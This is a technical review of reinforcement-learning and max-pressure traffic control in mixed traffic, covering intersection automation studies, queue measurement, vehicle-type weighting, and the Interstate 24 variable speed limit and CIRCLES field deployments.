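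At intersection I, automating 10% of vehicles hardly improves on having no control, and drivers wait more than three times as long as they would with working signals. Automated cars outperform the signals there only when they make up 60% of traffic, at which point the wait is 22 seconds. At intersections III and IV, they do so at 40%. For the next several years, this is therefore a way to limit delays during a power failure, and with one vehicle in ten automated, it would reduce them by only 4% at intersection I and 7% at intersection III.

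The study's best-known figure, an 86% cut in waiting compared with signals, comes from intersection II at 80% automation. This was the only intersection where the signals made waits longer than having no signals. Switching them off cut waiting by 58% even without automated cars, probably because they were badly timed for the traffic there. Compared with having no signals and no automated cars, the 80% policy cut waiting by 67%, while the policies for 10% and 20% automation made the intersection slower.

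The results also vary erratically with the automation rate. The wait at intersection IV rises from 9 seconds at 50% automation to 22 at 60%, and the wait at intersection III rises from 25 seconds at 60% to 44 at 80%. Islam and colleagues suggest that coordination becomes harder as control passes from human drivers to automated cars, or that dense groups of vehicles released by one intersection overload the next. Chance variation between training runs is a simpler explanation, since each rate has its own policy. Vinitsky and colleagues trained each of their bottleneck policies 35 times to account for such variation.

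Only cars can be automated, and they make up 70% of the mix, so the researchers had to reduce the share of other vehicle types to test automation rates above 70%. Semi-trailers and trucks together fall from 12% of traffic at 70% automation to 8% at 80% and 4% at 90%. Part of the drop in waits at intersection I above 70% automation, from 23 seconds to 13, may therefore come from having fewer heavy vehicles. If each heavy vehicle counts as two cars, the load on the road is about 7% lighter at 90% automation than at 70%. The cleanest comparison covers rates up to 70%, where the vehicle mix stays fixed and waits still fall from 122 seconds to 23.

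### Do rare vehicles gain most?

Islam and colleagues report a "rarity advantage": the less common a type of vehicle is, the more its waiting time falls compared with signals.

| Type | Share, 40% automated | Reduction | Share, 90% automated | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck | 1% | 60% | 0.3% | 87% |
| Pickup | 3% | 41% | 1% | 78% |
| Semi-trailer | 11% | 34% | 3.7% | 62% |
| Van | 15% | 25% | 5% | 62% |
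| Passenger car | 70% | 16% | 90% | 52% |

The order fits the claim at both rates. The trouble is how few trucks there were. Intersection I receives 1,157 vehicles an hour, and a run lasts 1,000 seconds, so each run has

1,157 × 1,000 / 3,600 ≈ 321 vehicles.

At 90% automation, 0.3% of the vehicles are trucks, or about one truck (0.96) per run. Ten runs at this intersection therefore include about ten trucks. With the other three intersections, the total is about 33 trucks, compared with about 9,900 cars.

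Whether 33 trucks are enough for a reliable average depends on how unevenly waiting times are distributed. Suppose nine in ten vehicles pass almost without stopping and one in ten waits 200 seconds. The average wait is then 20 seconds, close to the figures for vans and semi-trailers. Ten trucks would all avoid the long wait 35% of the time, and 33 trucks would do so 3% of the time. The trucks' average of 4.5 seconds may therefore not be due to chance, but a couple of long waits would have raised it a great deal.

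The study's own numbers give other reasons for doubt. Between 60% and 70% automation, the reduction for trucks falls from 80% to 57%, while the reduction for cars stays at 45%. The truck share is 1% at both rates, so rarity can't explain the drop. The comparison with signals is also uneven, because the published reductions imply that trucks waited only 35 seconds at the signals, while cars, vans and semi-trailers all waited 50 to 52. A red light holds every vehicle in the lane for about as long, so the trucks in the sample probably arrived on approaches, or at times, with shorter waits.

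Software can also distort averages over a handful of vehicles. If vehicle types are assigned at random, about 38% of runs at intersection I would contain no truck at 90% automation. A program that recorded a wait of zero for those runs would understate the average wait for trucks, and the error would grow as trucks became rarer. The published description doesn't make clear how such runs are counted. The averages by vehicle type also don't match those by intersection. At 90% automation, cars are nine-tenths of the traffic and waited 24 seconds on average, but the mean of the four intersections is 16 seconds.

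Islam and colleagues attribute the advantage to rare vehicles using the gaps that automated cars create while adding little to congestion themselves. This explanation is hard to accept as it stands, because if vehicles arrive in random order, a truck and a car that reach the intersection at the same moment have the same traffic ahead of them. A type's rarity limits how much it adds to overall congestion, but it doesn't shorten the queue that each vehicle of that type joins.

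Cars might gain least for a simpler reason, which is that only cars are automated and so only they are ever instructed to stop. A van or truck at the head of a queue goes when its driver finds a gap, while an automated car may wait there to benefit other vehicles. This would explain why cars gain least at every penetration rate, but not why trucks gain more than semi-trailers. Swapping the shares of trucks and vans, or automating some of the vans, would show how much a vehicle type's rarity affects its gain.

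Islam's (2025) master's thesis, *Beyond Traffic Signals*, repeats the 86% and 87% figures, and the waiting times in the later version of the paper match those in the first to the hundredth of a second. The claim therefore still rests on one set of simulations.

### Emissions and collisions

Carbon dioxide emissions rise more for heavy vehicles than for cars as automation increases. From 10% to 90% automation, they rise by 25% for cars, 52% for trucks and 61% for semi-trailers, though all stay below their levels with traffic signals. The abstract of the 2024 version by Islam and colleagues mentions only the comparison with signals, while the later abstract also reports the increase.

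But these are emissions per second, and a vehicle that waits less spends fewer seconds at the intersection, so emissions per trip may well have fallen while the published rate rose. Suppose a truck spends 40 seconds driving, plus its wait. At 10% automation it would spend 101 seconds at the intersection and emit about 860 grams. At 90% it would spend 45 seconds there and emit about 580 grams.

Collisions matter more for a scheme that sends vehicles across one another's paths without lights. The reward penalises conflicts, but Islam and colleagues evaluate only waiting, emissions and vehicle spacing. Fan (2025), in *Analyzing Collision Rates in Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, counted collisions in a network of 14 intersections with the same Stop or Go choice and training algorithm. Automated cars managed 12 of the intersections and signals managed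 the other two. In this setup, 1.6% of vehicles collided at 20% automation and 0.6% at 80%, compared with 6.9% and 2.8% for Fan's baseline. The 0.6% rate still represents 47 of 7,897 vehicles in under 17 minutes.

Real intersections are far less dangerous, so many of these collisions probably reflect how simulated drivers behave when another vehicle cuts across them. Fan varied the number of vehicles, the share of intersections with signals, and left turns, but not the types of vehicle. A semi-trailer takes almost twice as long as a car to clear the crossing and brakes less sharply, so collision counts by vehicle type would be a better measure of robustness than the average wait.

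### Feasible control, untested transfer

Islam and colleagues trained and tested each policy among the same vehicle types in the same proportions, so each is a specialist policy in that sense. Their results show that training can produce a useful controller in traffic with 12% heavy vehicles, at least when 40% of vehicles are automated. They deliberately left out policies trained only among cars because they considered such baselines unrealistic, so the study can't show how much performance such a policy would lose among trucks.

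The result shows that controllers can learn this kind of coordination among heavy vehicles without vehicle types in the observation. If a policy trained among cars failed at the same intersections, the likely remedy would be to retrain it among trucks rather than to redesign its sensors.

### Max pressure control

Most intersections will keep their lights, and max pressure is a strong hand-designed alternative to learned policies there. The controller gives the green light to the traffic with the longest queue behind the stop line and the most room beyond it. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks, which two research groups adapted to traffic signals in 2012 and 2013.

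For each movement from a road l to a road m, it calculates a weight:

w(l,m) = x(l,m) − Σ r(m,p) x(m,p).

x(l,m) is the number of vehicles waiting to move from road l to road m, x(m,p) is the number waiting on road m to continue to road p, and r(m,p) is the share of drivers on m who continue to p. Suppose 12 vehicles are waiting to enter a road where 5 are queuing to go straight and 10 to turn left, and that 80% of drivers on that road go straight and 20% turn left. The weight is 12 − (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) = 6.

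The controller multiplies each movement's weight by its saturation flow, the rate at which a queue discharges during green. It then adds up the results for each group of movements that can have green together, and gives green to the group with the highest total. It needs no demand forecast or central computer.

Max pressure has a guarantee that learned policies lack. If any signal plan could keep the queues in a network from growing without limit, max pressure will do so too. The proof shows that the expected change in the sum of the squared queue lengths from one step to the next is at most k − ε|X|, where |X| measures the total queue and k and ε are positive constants. This bound is negative when queues are long, so long queues tend to shrink. Averaged over time, the total queue can't exceed k/ε.

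The proof assumes that every turning movement has its own queue, that drivers turn in fixed proportions, and that queues take up no space. The last assumption is least accurate for trucks. With SUMO's vehicle lengths and gaps, a 300-metre lane holds 40 stopped cars but only 15 semi-trailers, so a road can be full even when its vehicle count is low. Some versions divide the queue by the road's capacity in vehicles, which helps only if that capacity reflects the mix of vehicles using the road.

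Vehicle types also affect the saturation flow. If trucks halve the rate at which an approach discharges, the network can handle less demand, and a controller that still uses the figure for cars will overestimate how many vehicles a green light there lets through. This error is easier to correct than a learned policy's, because the saturation flow is a single number that an engineer can measure again. Al Asif and colleagues describe a 2015 method by Xiao and colleagues that continuously re-estimates the saturation flow from recent data. A controller using this method could adjust to a morning with many trucks without retraining.

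PressLight and MPLight, two widely used reinforcement learning designs, train a policy to choose the lights, using pressure as the reward. Al Asif and colleagues point out that such policies lack the guarantee of max-pressure control, since they aren't required to pick the movement with the highest pressure.

The other method keeps max pressure as the main controller and uses learning to adjust part of it. In a 2024 controller by Agarwal and colleagues for heterogeneous traffic, max pressure selects which approach gets the next green and a learned policy sets how long it lasts. This division suits mixed traffic because the time a queue needs to clear changes when trucks or motorcycles replace some of the cars. *Stability-Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneity-Aware Composite Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control* (2026), by Zhu and Tan, goes further and aims to preserve the stability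 guarantee whatever the policy learns. Despite its title, the paper mainly addresses differences in sensing, such as road detectors and connected vehicles, rather than differences between vehicles.

Studies in this field also still usually simulate identical cars. Al Asif and colleagues compared six versions of max pressure on a simulated grid of 64 intersections where every vehicle was 5 metres long. Delays depended strongly on the decision interval, which they varied from 6 to 24 seconds. In a 6-second green, a car at the stop line can travel 47 metres, but a semi-trailer can travel only 18, barely enough for its rear to cross the line. The best interval for cars may therefore be too short for a queue that includes trucks.

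### Measuring a queue without lanes

Max pressure and most learned signal policies need a queue length. A detector can count vehicles as they pass on a road with lanes, but where drivers ignore lanes, the vehicles may not form a line to count.

Chauhan and Sen (2024), in *FrugalLight*, found that counting vehicles from camera images works poorly in dense traffic and at night. They tested two versions of YOLO, a common image-recognition network, on labelled traffic images. The larger version found 62% of the vehicles, and only 38% of its detections were correct, so it would report about 163 vehicles for every 100 on the road. The smaller version found 49% of the vehicles, and 63% of its detections were correct, so it would report about 78. A policy trained on exact counts in a simulator would therefore receive queue lengths about 63% too high from the larger version and 22% too low from the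 smaller one.

Chauhan and Sen instead measured how much of the road is covered. Their software keeps an image of the empty road, subtracts it from each new frame, and calculates the share of the surface that has changed. A second step removes the moving parts, which leaves the stationary traffic. Both values run from 0 for an empty road to 1 for a full one. The method works under street lighting and processes six frames a second on a cheap roadside computer. They collected 40 complete days of measurements in late 2020 with six cameras at a three-way intersection in New Delhi.

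Covered area automatically weights each vehicle type by its size, but these weights can differ from published car equivalents. By the dimensions in Islam and colleagues' table, a semi-trailer covers as much road as 4.7 cars and a truck as much as 1.9. A motorcycle 2.2 metres long and 0.9 metres wide covers as much as 0.22 of a car, about half of Transport for London's value of 0.4. Tall vehicles such as buses add a further error because they hide the road behind them from the camera, and the software counts the hidden road as occupied.

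A fully covered road may also empty within seconds of the light turning green if it is packed with motorcycles, but take several times as long if it is packed with trucks. A policy that observes only the covered area is therefore as exposed to concept shift as one that counts vehicles.

Nandakumar, Banerjee and Vanajakshi (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Traffic Signal Design to Minimize Queue Lengths*, argue that queues are easier to measure than individual delays in traffic without lanes. They count a vehicle as queuing when its speed is below 0.1 m/s, and use the longest queue in any lane as the queue for the whole approach. Both choices fit cars better than motorcycles. A rider who creeps forward between stopped cars at walking pace never counts as queuing, however long it takes to reach the front. The longest queue in any lane is also clearly defined only if each vehicle belongs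 to a lane.

*A probe-based demand responsive signal control for isolated intersections* (2023) estimates queues without counting vehicles. It uses the travel times of a sample of vehicles and a mathematical model of traffic with limited lane discipline, and its estimates were close to the real queues. However, if most of the sampled vehicles are motorcycles that slip past the queue, the data will understate how long cars and buses wait.

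### What weighting by vehicle type changes

If a controller can tell vehicle types apart, its designers must decide how much each type counts. Suppose 10 cars wait on one road and 20 motorcycles on another, and the roads beyond the intersection are empty. If each car needs 2 seconds of green and a motorcycle counts as 0.4 cars, each motorcycle needs 0.8 seconds.

If the controller counts vehicles, the motorcycles have a pressure of 20 × 1.25 vehicles a second, or 25, and the cars have 10 × 0.5, or 5, so the motorcycles go first. But if it counts passenger-car equivalents, the 20 motorcycles become 8 cars with a pressure of 4, and the cars go first instead.

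The same choice affects a learned policy through its reward. If the 20 motorcycles go first, they need 16 seconds, and the 10 cars wait a total of 160 seconds. If the cars go first, they need 20 seconds, and the motorcycles wait a total of 400 seconds. A policy that minimises waiting per vehicle will therefore learn to release motorcycles first. If each motorcycle's wait is weighted by 0.4, the motorcycles' total also becomes 160, and the order makes no difference. In general, if each vehicle's weight is proportional to the green time it uses, no type gains or loses from its size.

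Counting people would give priority to a busy bus, as at the bottleneck, but it would also give motorcycles priority over cars, because a motorcycle with one rider moves 1.25 people per second of green time and a car with 1.5 people moves 0.75.

Al Asif and colleagues describe a max pressure controller by Ahmed and colleagues that multiplies each movement's weight by the average number of people per waiting vehicle. On the roads beyond the intersection, it still counts vehicles rather than people, because the room left on a road depends on how many vehicles are on it. In simulations, bus journeys became much faster and cars were delayed only slightly more.

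A 2025 controller by Li and colleagues also accounts for bicycles and other non-motorised vehicles on separate tracks, applying a factor of 0.22 to each bicycle. When motor traffic fills more than 85% of its queuing space, the controller leaves bicycles out of its calculation, so cyclists have no influence on the lights when the road is most congested. In simulation, queues became shorter for both motorised and non-motorised traffic.

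Nabizada's master's thesis from Munich, *Implementation of An Urban Traffic Signal Control Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2025), trains a policy that counts queued vehicles separately by mode and is penalised more heavily for waiting buses. Every 10 seconds the policy chooses which movements get green. Compared with fixed signals, it reduced average delay for buses and every other mode. The detectors reach only 70 metres, enough for nine stopped cars or not quite five city buses. A longer queue of buses would produce the same count as a queue of five, so the extra weight per bus partly compensates for buses that the detectors miss.

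### Gains measured so far

Nandakumar and colleagues report the clearest figure for a learned signal in this line of work. Their policy shortened average queues by about 29% compared with Webster's method, a standard formula for fixed signal timings. Every 5 seconds, the policy can end, continue or extend the current green, within limits of 10 and 40 seconds. The reward combines a penalty for the current queue (weight 0.4) with a bonus for any reduction since the last step (weight 0.6). Over a long run, reductions and increases in the queue largely cancel out, so the bonus mainly helps training by giving quicker feedback.

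Although Indian traffic motivated the work, the simulated intersection has two lanes of ordinary width on each approach, and the reward depends on queues in those lanes. The 29% result is good evidence that the policy beats fixed timings, but weak evidence about how it would perform on streets where drivers don't keep to lanes. The design accounts for vehicle size only in the length of the yellow light. The researchers calculated that a vehicle 10.2 metres long needs 4.6 seconds, and rounded this up to 5. By the same formula, a 16.5-metre semi-trailer would need 5.2 seconds.

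Chauhan and Sen trained on traffic recorded in New Delhi, which is closer to real conditions. Their policy matched learned controllers that need exact vehicle counts while using about a tenth of the computing and communication resources, and it improved throughput and travel time over traditional methods. The comparison still took place in a simulator, after the researchers converted measured road coverage into simulated vehicles. That conversion weakens the comparison as a test of vehicle mix, because one truck and several motorcycles can cover the same area of road.

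There is some evidence from real streets for hand-designed methods. Al Asif and colleagues describe a trial, published by Dixit and colleagues in 2020, at seven intersections in India and Indonesia. The controller divided green time according to delays in crowdsourced traffic data and generally reduced waiting compared with fixed signals. It was inspired by max pressure but did not account for traffic beyond the intersection, and it involved no learning.

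There is little evidence on learned signals in motorcycle-heavy traffic, and not much has been added since 2023. That year, Savithramma and Sumathi's *Intelligent traffic signal controller for heterogeneous traffic using reinforcement learning* noted that existing solutions assumed homogeneous traffic, although most countries have mixed traffic. *HumanLight*, a 2023 paper on a learned controller designed to favour shared rides, made the same criticism of the leading studies of the time. In November 2026, Al Asif and colleagues still found that max pressure research rarely included motorcycles and scooters, considered freight mostly in terms of emissions, and added only one further class of road user at a time. A signal in Delhi or Hanoi has to serve cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and pedestrians in the same cycle.

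## Two learned controllers on a real highway, Interstate 24 in Tennessee

Two research projects have used learned controllers in real traffic on Interstate 24, near Nashville. One sets the speed limits on 67 overhead gantries and went live on 8 March 2024. The other sent 100 specially equipped cars into traffic in November 2022 to smooth stop-and-go waves. Heavy vehicles make up about 12% of the traffic, according to the vehicle shares that Islam and colleagues used for this highway, so both controllers have operated among trucks, which no Bay Bridge policy has done. It is harder to tell how much the trucks affected the controllers, because both projects' main results average over all vehicles.

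### Training the speed-limit policy

The signs are mainly for safety. When traffic has stopped ahead, lower speed limits upstream slow approaching drivers in stages, so fewer have to brake hard at the back of the queue.

In *MARVEL*, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) trained the policy in TransModeler, a commercial traffic simulator. They modelled seven miles of the westbound highway, with four lanes and a speed-limit sign every half mile. The policy controlled eight signs upstream of a busy on-ramp, and the other seven always showed 70 mph. For the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour arrived on the highway and about 1,000 per lane on the two-lane ramp, which produced a queue. The researchers then halved the highway inflow so that the queue could clear. They had only 5% of the simulated drivers obey the signs, because they expected low compliance on the real road. The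 signs affected more than that 5%, since a driver who obeys also slows those behind.

All eight signs use the same policy, which takes five inputs for each sign. Four are the average speed and the occupancy (the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor) at the sign's own sensor and at the next sensor upstream. The fifth is the speed limit just set for the next sign downstream. The policy sets the limits one sign at a time, starting with the sign furthest downstream, and each limit is 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

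The reward is a weighted sum of three terms:

- The adaptability term (weight 0.2) is −10 if traffic is moving at 35 mph or less and the sign shows anything other than 30.
- The safety term (weight 0.3) rewards limits that step down gradually towards a queue. It penalises a limit more than 10 mph above the next one downstream, so a 70 followed by a 50 costs 4 points.
- The mobility term (weight 0.5) rises with the measured speed, from 0 in standing traffic to 0.38 at 35 mph and 1 at 70 mph.

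None of these terms counts vehicles, so the policy can't raise its reward by letting cars through ahead of trucks, as a Bay Bridge policy could if it observed vehicle types.

*MARVEL* gives no vehicle mix for the simulated traffic. It states only that the researchers kept TransModeler's default car-following model and parameters. The speed-limit policy may therefore have trained among trucks, unlike the Bay Bridge policies.

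### Testing on a longer road

Zhang and colleagues next tested the policy, without retraining, on a simulated 17-mile stretch with 34 signs. The first scenario had two bottlenecks and kept compliance at 5%. The second and third had one bottleneck each, with compliance at 50% and 100% respectively. They ran each scenario ten times and compared the policy both with no control and with a rule-based algorithm already in use on I-24, which posts a limit close to the slowest speed measured ahead.

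The learned policy and the rule-based algorithm slowed traffic about equally smoothly, but the learned policy caused much less delay. At 5% compliance, the learned policy (with the masking described below) made the longest queue 29% longer than with no control, while the rule-based algorithm made it 50% longer. At 50% compliance, the learned policy made the queue 2.4 times as long as with no control, and the rule-based algorithm made it 5.8 times as long.

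*MARVEL*'s headline figures are a 63.4% improvement in safety over no control and a 58.6% improvement in mobility over the rule. These match the results at 50% compliance. At the 5% compliance used in training, the improvements are 58% and 14%.

The queue was always shortest without control because the simulation, unlike the Bay Bridge model, has no capacity drop for a controller to prevent. The speed-limit policy learned to warn drivers without adding too much delay, so its success on I-24 does not show that a learned policy can increase throughput at a bottleneck.

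These tests varied the road, the demand, the number of signs and the share of drivers who comply, but not the vehicle mix.

### From the simulator to the gantries

The researchers released the policy in stages. They first gave it sensor data from I-24 for 8 January 2024 and recorded the speed limits it chose, without posting them. The policy responded sensibly to several stop-and-go waves in the morning peak and to congestion after a crash at about 9:10, although it had never trained on a crash. It then ran on live data, without controlling the signs, until the launch in March. These trials could show whether the chosen limits suited the traffic, but not how drivers would react to them.

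The team tests each new version of the software on live data for about a month, then connects it to the traffic centre's system and works through a checklist before letting it control the signs. By December 2024, the team had made 16 releases.

The software described in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the policy within the highway authority's rules. The federal manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that lead into slower traffic. The software enforces this by action masking, which removes forbidden limits before the policy chooses. For example, if the next sign downstream shows 40 mph, the policy can choose 30, 40 or 50 mph but not 60 or 70.

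Three safety guards then check the result and can replace it:

- The speed-matching guard keeps limits close to the measured speed. If the policy chooses 30 while traffic is moving at 44 mph and the next sign shows 30, the guard posts 40. If the policy chooses 70 while occupancy is above a set threshold, the guard posts the measured speed rounded up to the next multiple of 10.
- The maximum-limit guard lowers any limit that is above the legal maximum for that stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places.
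- The debounce guard removes single peaks, such as a 60 between a 30 and a 50. In the 2024 paper it replaces the peak with the lower of the two neighbouring limits, and in the 2025 paper with the higher.

The signs' operating conditions also differ from training in ways unrelated to vehicles. For example, the simulated sensors reported every 60 seconds, while the real ones report every 30.

### How often the guards changed a limit

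*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, a 2025 evaluation by the same team, covers 34,032,683 decisions from the first six months. One decision every 30 seconds for each of 67 signs would total about 35.5 million over 184 days, so the records are nearly complete. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which the policy's choice was kept and the percentage determined by each guard.

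| Signs and hours | Policy | Speed matching | Maximum limit | Debounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound, all signs | 81.3 | 1.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 |
| Westbound, 70 mph signs | 98.4 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Same signs, morning peak | 93.0 | 5.2 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Eastbound, all signs | 87.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| Eastbound, 70 mph signs | 97.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Same signs, afternoon peak | 86.5 | 11.7 | 0 | 1.8 |

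The often-quoted 98% applies only to signs with the normal maximum of 70 mph. Six of the 34 westbound signs have a lower maximum. The policy was trained with a single maximum for every sign, so in light traffic it keeps choosing 70 mph at those six, and the guard keeps correcting it. The designers knew about this small distribution shift, and a one-line rule handles it completely. No such rule exists for a changed vehicle mix, because no sensor reading gives the mix directly.

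The daily averages also include the night, when almost any sensible controller would post a limit of 70. In the eastbound afternoon peak, the guards changed 13.5% of limits. If that peak lasts four hours, those changes make up about 2.25% of the day's decisions, nearly all of the 2.4% that the guards changed over the whole day. The policy therefore needs correcting mainly in heavy traffic, when trucks would also have the largest effect.

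The guard rate is a poor measure of robustness to trucks. The speed-matching guard checks the policy's choice only when that choice is 30 or 70, so a poor choice of 50 usually goes through unchanged. Cases where the mask prevented a limit also count as the policy's own decisions. The guards check only whether a limit follows the rules, so if a group of trucks changed how traffic slowed down and the policy posted a legal but unhelpful limit, the guard rate would stay the same.

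A higher guard rate would not indicate that trucks were the cause either. The rate of changes is almost twice as high in the eastbound peak as in the westbound peak, but the length of the queues and the number of waves could differ between morning and afternoon, as could the truck share. Zhang and colleagues found that the policy needs the guards mostly inside congestion and where congestion is dissolving, which suggests that the guard rate depends heavily on the pattern of congestion.

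### Warnings and crashes

The 2025 evaluation checked the warnings from 15 weekday mornings in June 2024 against detailed speed data from the I-24 MOTION cameras. It simulated vehicles travelling at the recorded speed of each lane. Whenever one slowed to below 30 mph between two signs, the first sign should have shown 30 as the vehicle passed. The signs did so in 88.6% of cases. The rule-based algorithm, which ran on the same data without controlling the signs, would have done so in 74.4%.

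The 88.6% is the share of slowdowns that came with a warning. Only 1.6% of warnings were false, meaning that the vehicle never slowed to 40 mph or less before the next sign.

The choice of test data made a large difference. The policy would have warned of 98% of slowdowns if judged by the same roadside sensor data that it uses, because averaging speeds over time and across lanes hides brief drops. With the detailed camera data as its input, the policy would have warned of 94%. Better sensor data could therefore remove almost half of the missed warnings without retraining.

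The policy also responds quickly to unexpected congestion. Across 546 events in the first half of 2024, it reacted in less than a minute on average, compared with just over two minutes for the rule-based algorithm. In the 337 cases that traffic centre staff recorded, they made their entry more than nine minutes after the congestion began. Some staff now treat an unusual drop in the speed limits as a sign that something has happened.

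The simulation doesn't distinguish vehicle types, so the 88.6% doesn't measure whether truck drivers get equally useful warnings. Trucks need more distance to brake, but this should rarely be a problem. A vehicle slowing from 70 to 30 mph at a gentle 1 m/s² needs 400 metres, and the signs spread that slowdown over a mile and a half (about 2,400 metres), from the first 60 mph sign to the first 30 mph sign.

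The evidence on crashes is weaker. Variable limits began on 20 June 2023, and the evaluation compares the year before with the year after. It separates crashes that happened while the nearest sign showed a reduced limit from all other crashes. For the earlier year, it uses the times when the sign would have shown a reduced limit.

| Crashes per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced limit | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
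| Normal limit | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The widely quoted 26% reduction appears to be the gap between the first two changes. That gap measures the signs' effect only if crashes in slowing traffic would also have risen by 12% without them. Total crashes barely changed, from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6%.

Chance could explain part of the 14% fall in crashes. Over a full year, the fall is from roughly 221 crashes to 190, a difference of about one and a half standard errors if crashes are independent. The halving of secondary crashes, which follow from an earlier crash, is much less likely to be due to chance.

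These results also provide little evidence about the learned policy, because the rule-based algorithm controlled the signs for most of the second year. The learned policy ran only for about the last 15 weeks, and the analysis pools the two. It gives no separate figures for crashes involving trucks, and none of the evaluation's other results distinguish vehicle classes.

### Comparing simulated and real observations

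Zhang and colleagues also measured how much the observations on the real road differ from those in the simulator. They drew 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and 1,000 from the westbound peak on each of ten days, then calculated the Wasserstein distance between every pair of these 20 sets.

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other. For two sets of n points, it can be written as

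W = min (1/n) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|,

where the minimum is over all ways of pairing the points of the first set with those of the second. For single numbers, the best pairing puts both sets in order. If a simulated sensor records 30, 50 and 70 mph and a real one records 20, 50 and 60, the distance is (10 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 6.7 mph. The policy's observations contain five numbers each, so the distance between two of them is a distance in five dimensions, after rescaling each number to lie between 0 and 1.

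The simulated sets were very close to one another. Real days differed more from each other, and the simulated sets differed from the real ones even more. The guards rarely had to change the policy's choices, so the researchers concluded that the policy is robust to this mismatch. Their conclusion depends on how well the rate of guard interventions measures robustness.

The distance combines every cause of the mismatch, including trucks, demand, weather, sensor errors and the layout of the ramps. The policy also contributes, because one of the five numbers is the speed limit it has just chosen for the next sign downstream. Zhang and colleagues name diverse vehicle types among the complications of real traffic, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

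Trucks probably shift the readings much less than ordinary changes in congestion do. If the rescaling covers speeds of 0 to 70 mph, a 10 mph drop in traffic speed shifts the speed reading by 0.14. If the occupancy scale runs from 0% to 100%, adding 12% heavy vehicles shifts the occupancy reading by only about 0.02, as calculated next.

A small distance would not rule out a problem with trucks either. The distance compares the policy's observations, so it can detect covariate shift but not concept shift. For example, if the simulated and real sensors both measure 45 mph and 20% occupancy, the distance between the two observations is zero, even if the real traffic includes several loaded trucks that will take longer to regain speed.

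### Trucks in the occupancy readings

Unlike the Bay Bridge policies, the speed-limit policy receives a number that depends partly on vehicle length. A vehicle of length L moving at speed v stays in a detection zone of length d for (L + d)/v seconds. If q vehicles pass each second, then

occupancy = q(L + d)/v.

If every vehicle is a 5-metre car, a lane that carries 1,500 vehicles an hour at 60 mph has an occupancy of about 11%, measured over a detection zone 2 metres long. With the I-24 mix, the average length rises to 6.4 metres and the occupancy to 13%. The policy therefore receives a reading that indicates heavier traffic, although the speed and number of vehicles are the same.

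But 1,800 cars an hour at the same speed would also give 13% occupancy, and the policy can't distinguish the two situations. The error is fairly small. The Highway Capacity Manual counts each heavy vehicle as 2.0 cars on level ground, which makes the mixed traffic equivalent to 1,680 cars an hour. Occupancy therefore overstates the load by 7%, while a plain count of 1,500 vehicles understates it by 11%.

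An earlier version of the policy also received the traffic volume. Average vehicle length could then have been calculated from volume, speed and occupancy, since L + d = occupancy × v/q. Zhang and colleagues removed volume because in their tests it was mostly uninformative and possibly misleading. That may well have been right for the simulated traffic, especially if its vehicle mix never changed, but volume could be more useful where the truck share varies from hour to hour.

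The policy relies heavily on occupancy and speed when it changes between low and high limits, and the speed-matching guard uses occupancy to determine when to check a limit of 70. There are often several sensors between two signs. According to *MARVEL*, when some of them have high occupancy and others low, the software uses data from the one with the highest. A group of trucks passing one sensor could therefore determine which data the policy receives.

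The consequences should usually be mild. If trucks push occupancy over the guard's threshold while traffic is moving at 62 mph, the guard rounds up to 70 and nothing changes. The system also depends less on vehicle type than a bottleneck controller, because it doesn't have to estimate how long a group of vehicles will take to clear a merge. If trucks cause a slowdown, the sensors record the lower speeds and the signs can warn drivers as they would for any other slowdown.

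### One hundred cars in live traffic

CIRCLES, a project that aims to save energy by smoothing stop-and-go waves, ran the November 2022 test. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) reports that it was then the largest experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses "heterogeneous" to describe the fleet of controlled cars, which were Nissan Rogues, Cadillac XT5s and Toyota RAV4s. These models differed in the data and controls that the researchers could access, but all three are passenger SUVs.

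A central server used commercial traffic data to suggest target speeds, and software in each car controlled how the car followed them. The data arrived about three minutes late and averaged all lanes over roughly half a mile, so the server added more recent reports from the test cars.

Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) developed two learned controllers in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*. One sets the car's acceleration directly. The other, which they used in the test, adjusts the speed and following gap settings on the car's own adaptive cruise control. The cruise control still controls the distance and brakes for whatever is ahead, which limits the harm a policy can do behind an unfamiliar vehicle. The policy's settings can make the car follow a truck inefficiently.

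### Training behind a recorded drive

The researchers trained the controllers behind recorded drives to avoid simulating a whole highway realistically. In each simulation, the first vehicle in a single lane replays the speeds of a real trip on I-24. The automated car follows it, with 24 simulated human drivers behind, for a penetration rate of 4%. The human drivers all use the Intelligent Driver Model with the same parameters, chosen so that waves grow as they pass back through the traffic.

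For the deployed controller, the reward at each step is

r = −c₁E − c₂|a| − c₃(v − v*)² − c₄G.

E is the average fuel use of the automated car and its followers, a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, and v* is the target speed from the server. G is 1 if the gap ahead is too small or too large and 0 otherwise, and the c values are weights. The last term matters because the controller could otherwise save fuel by stopping the car.

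In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained the acceleration version on four recorded trips with different wave patterns, cut into 50-second pieces, and tested it on six other trips. Training took about six hours on 90 processors.

This method includes the effect of some trucks without simulating any. If a truck slowed the traffic ahead of the recorded vehicle, the recording includes the delay and the driver's response. The policy is therefore trained on slowdowns from real mixed traffic.

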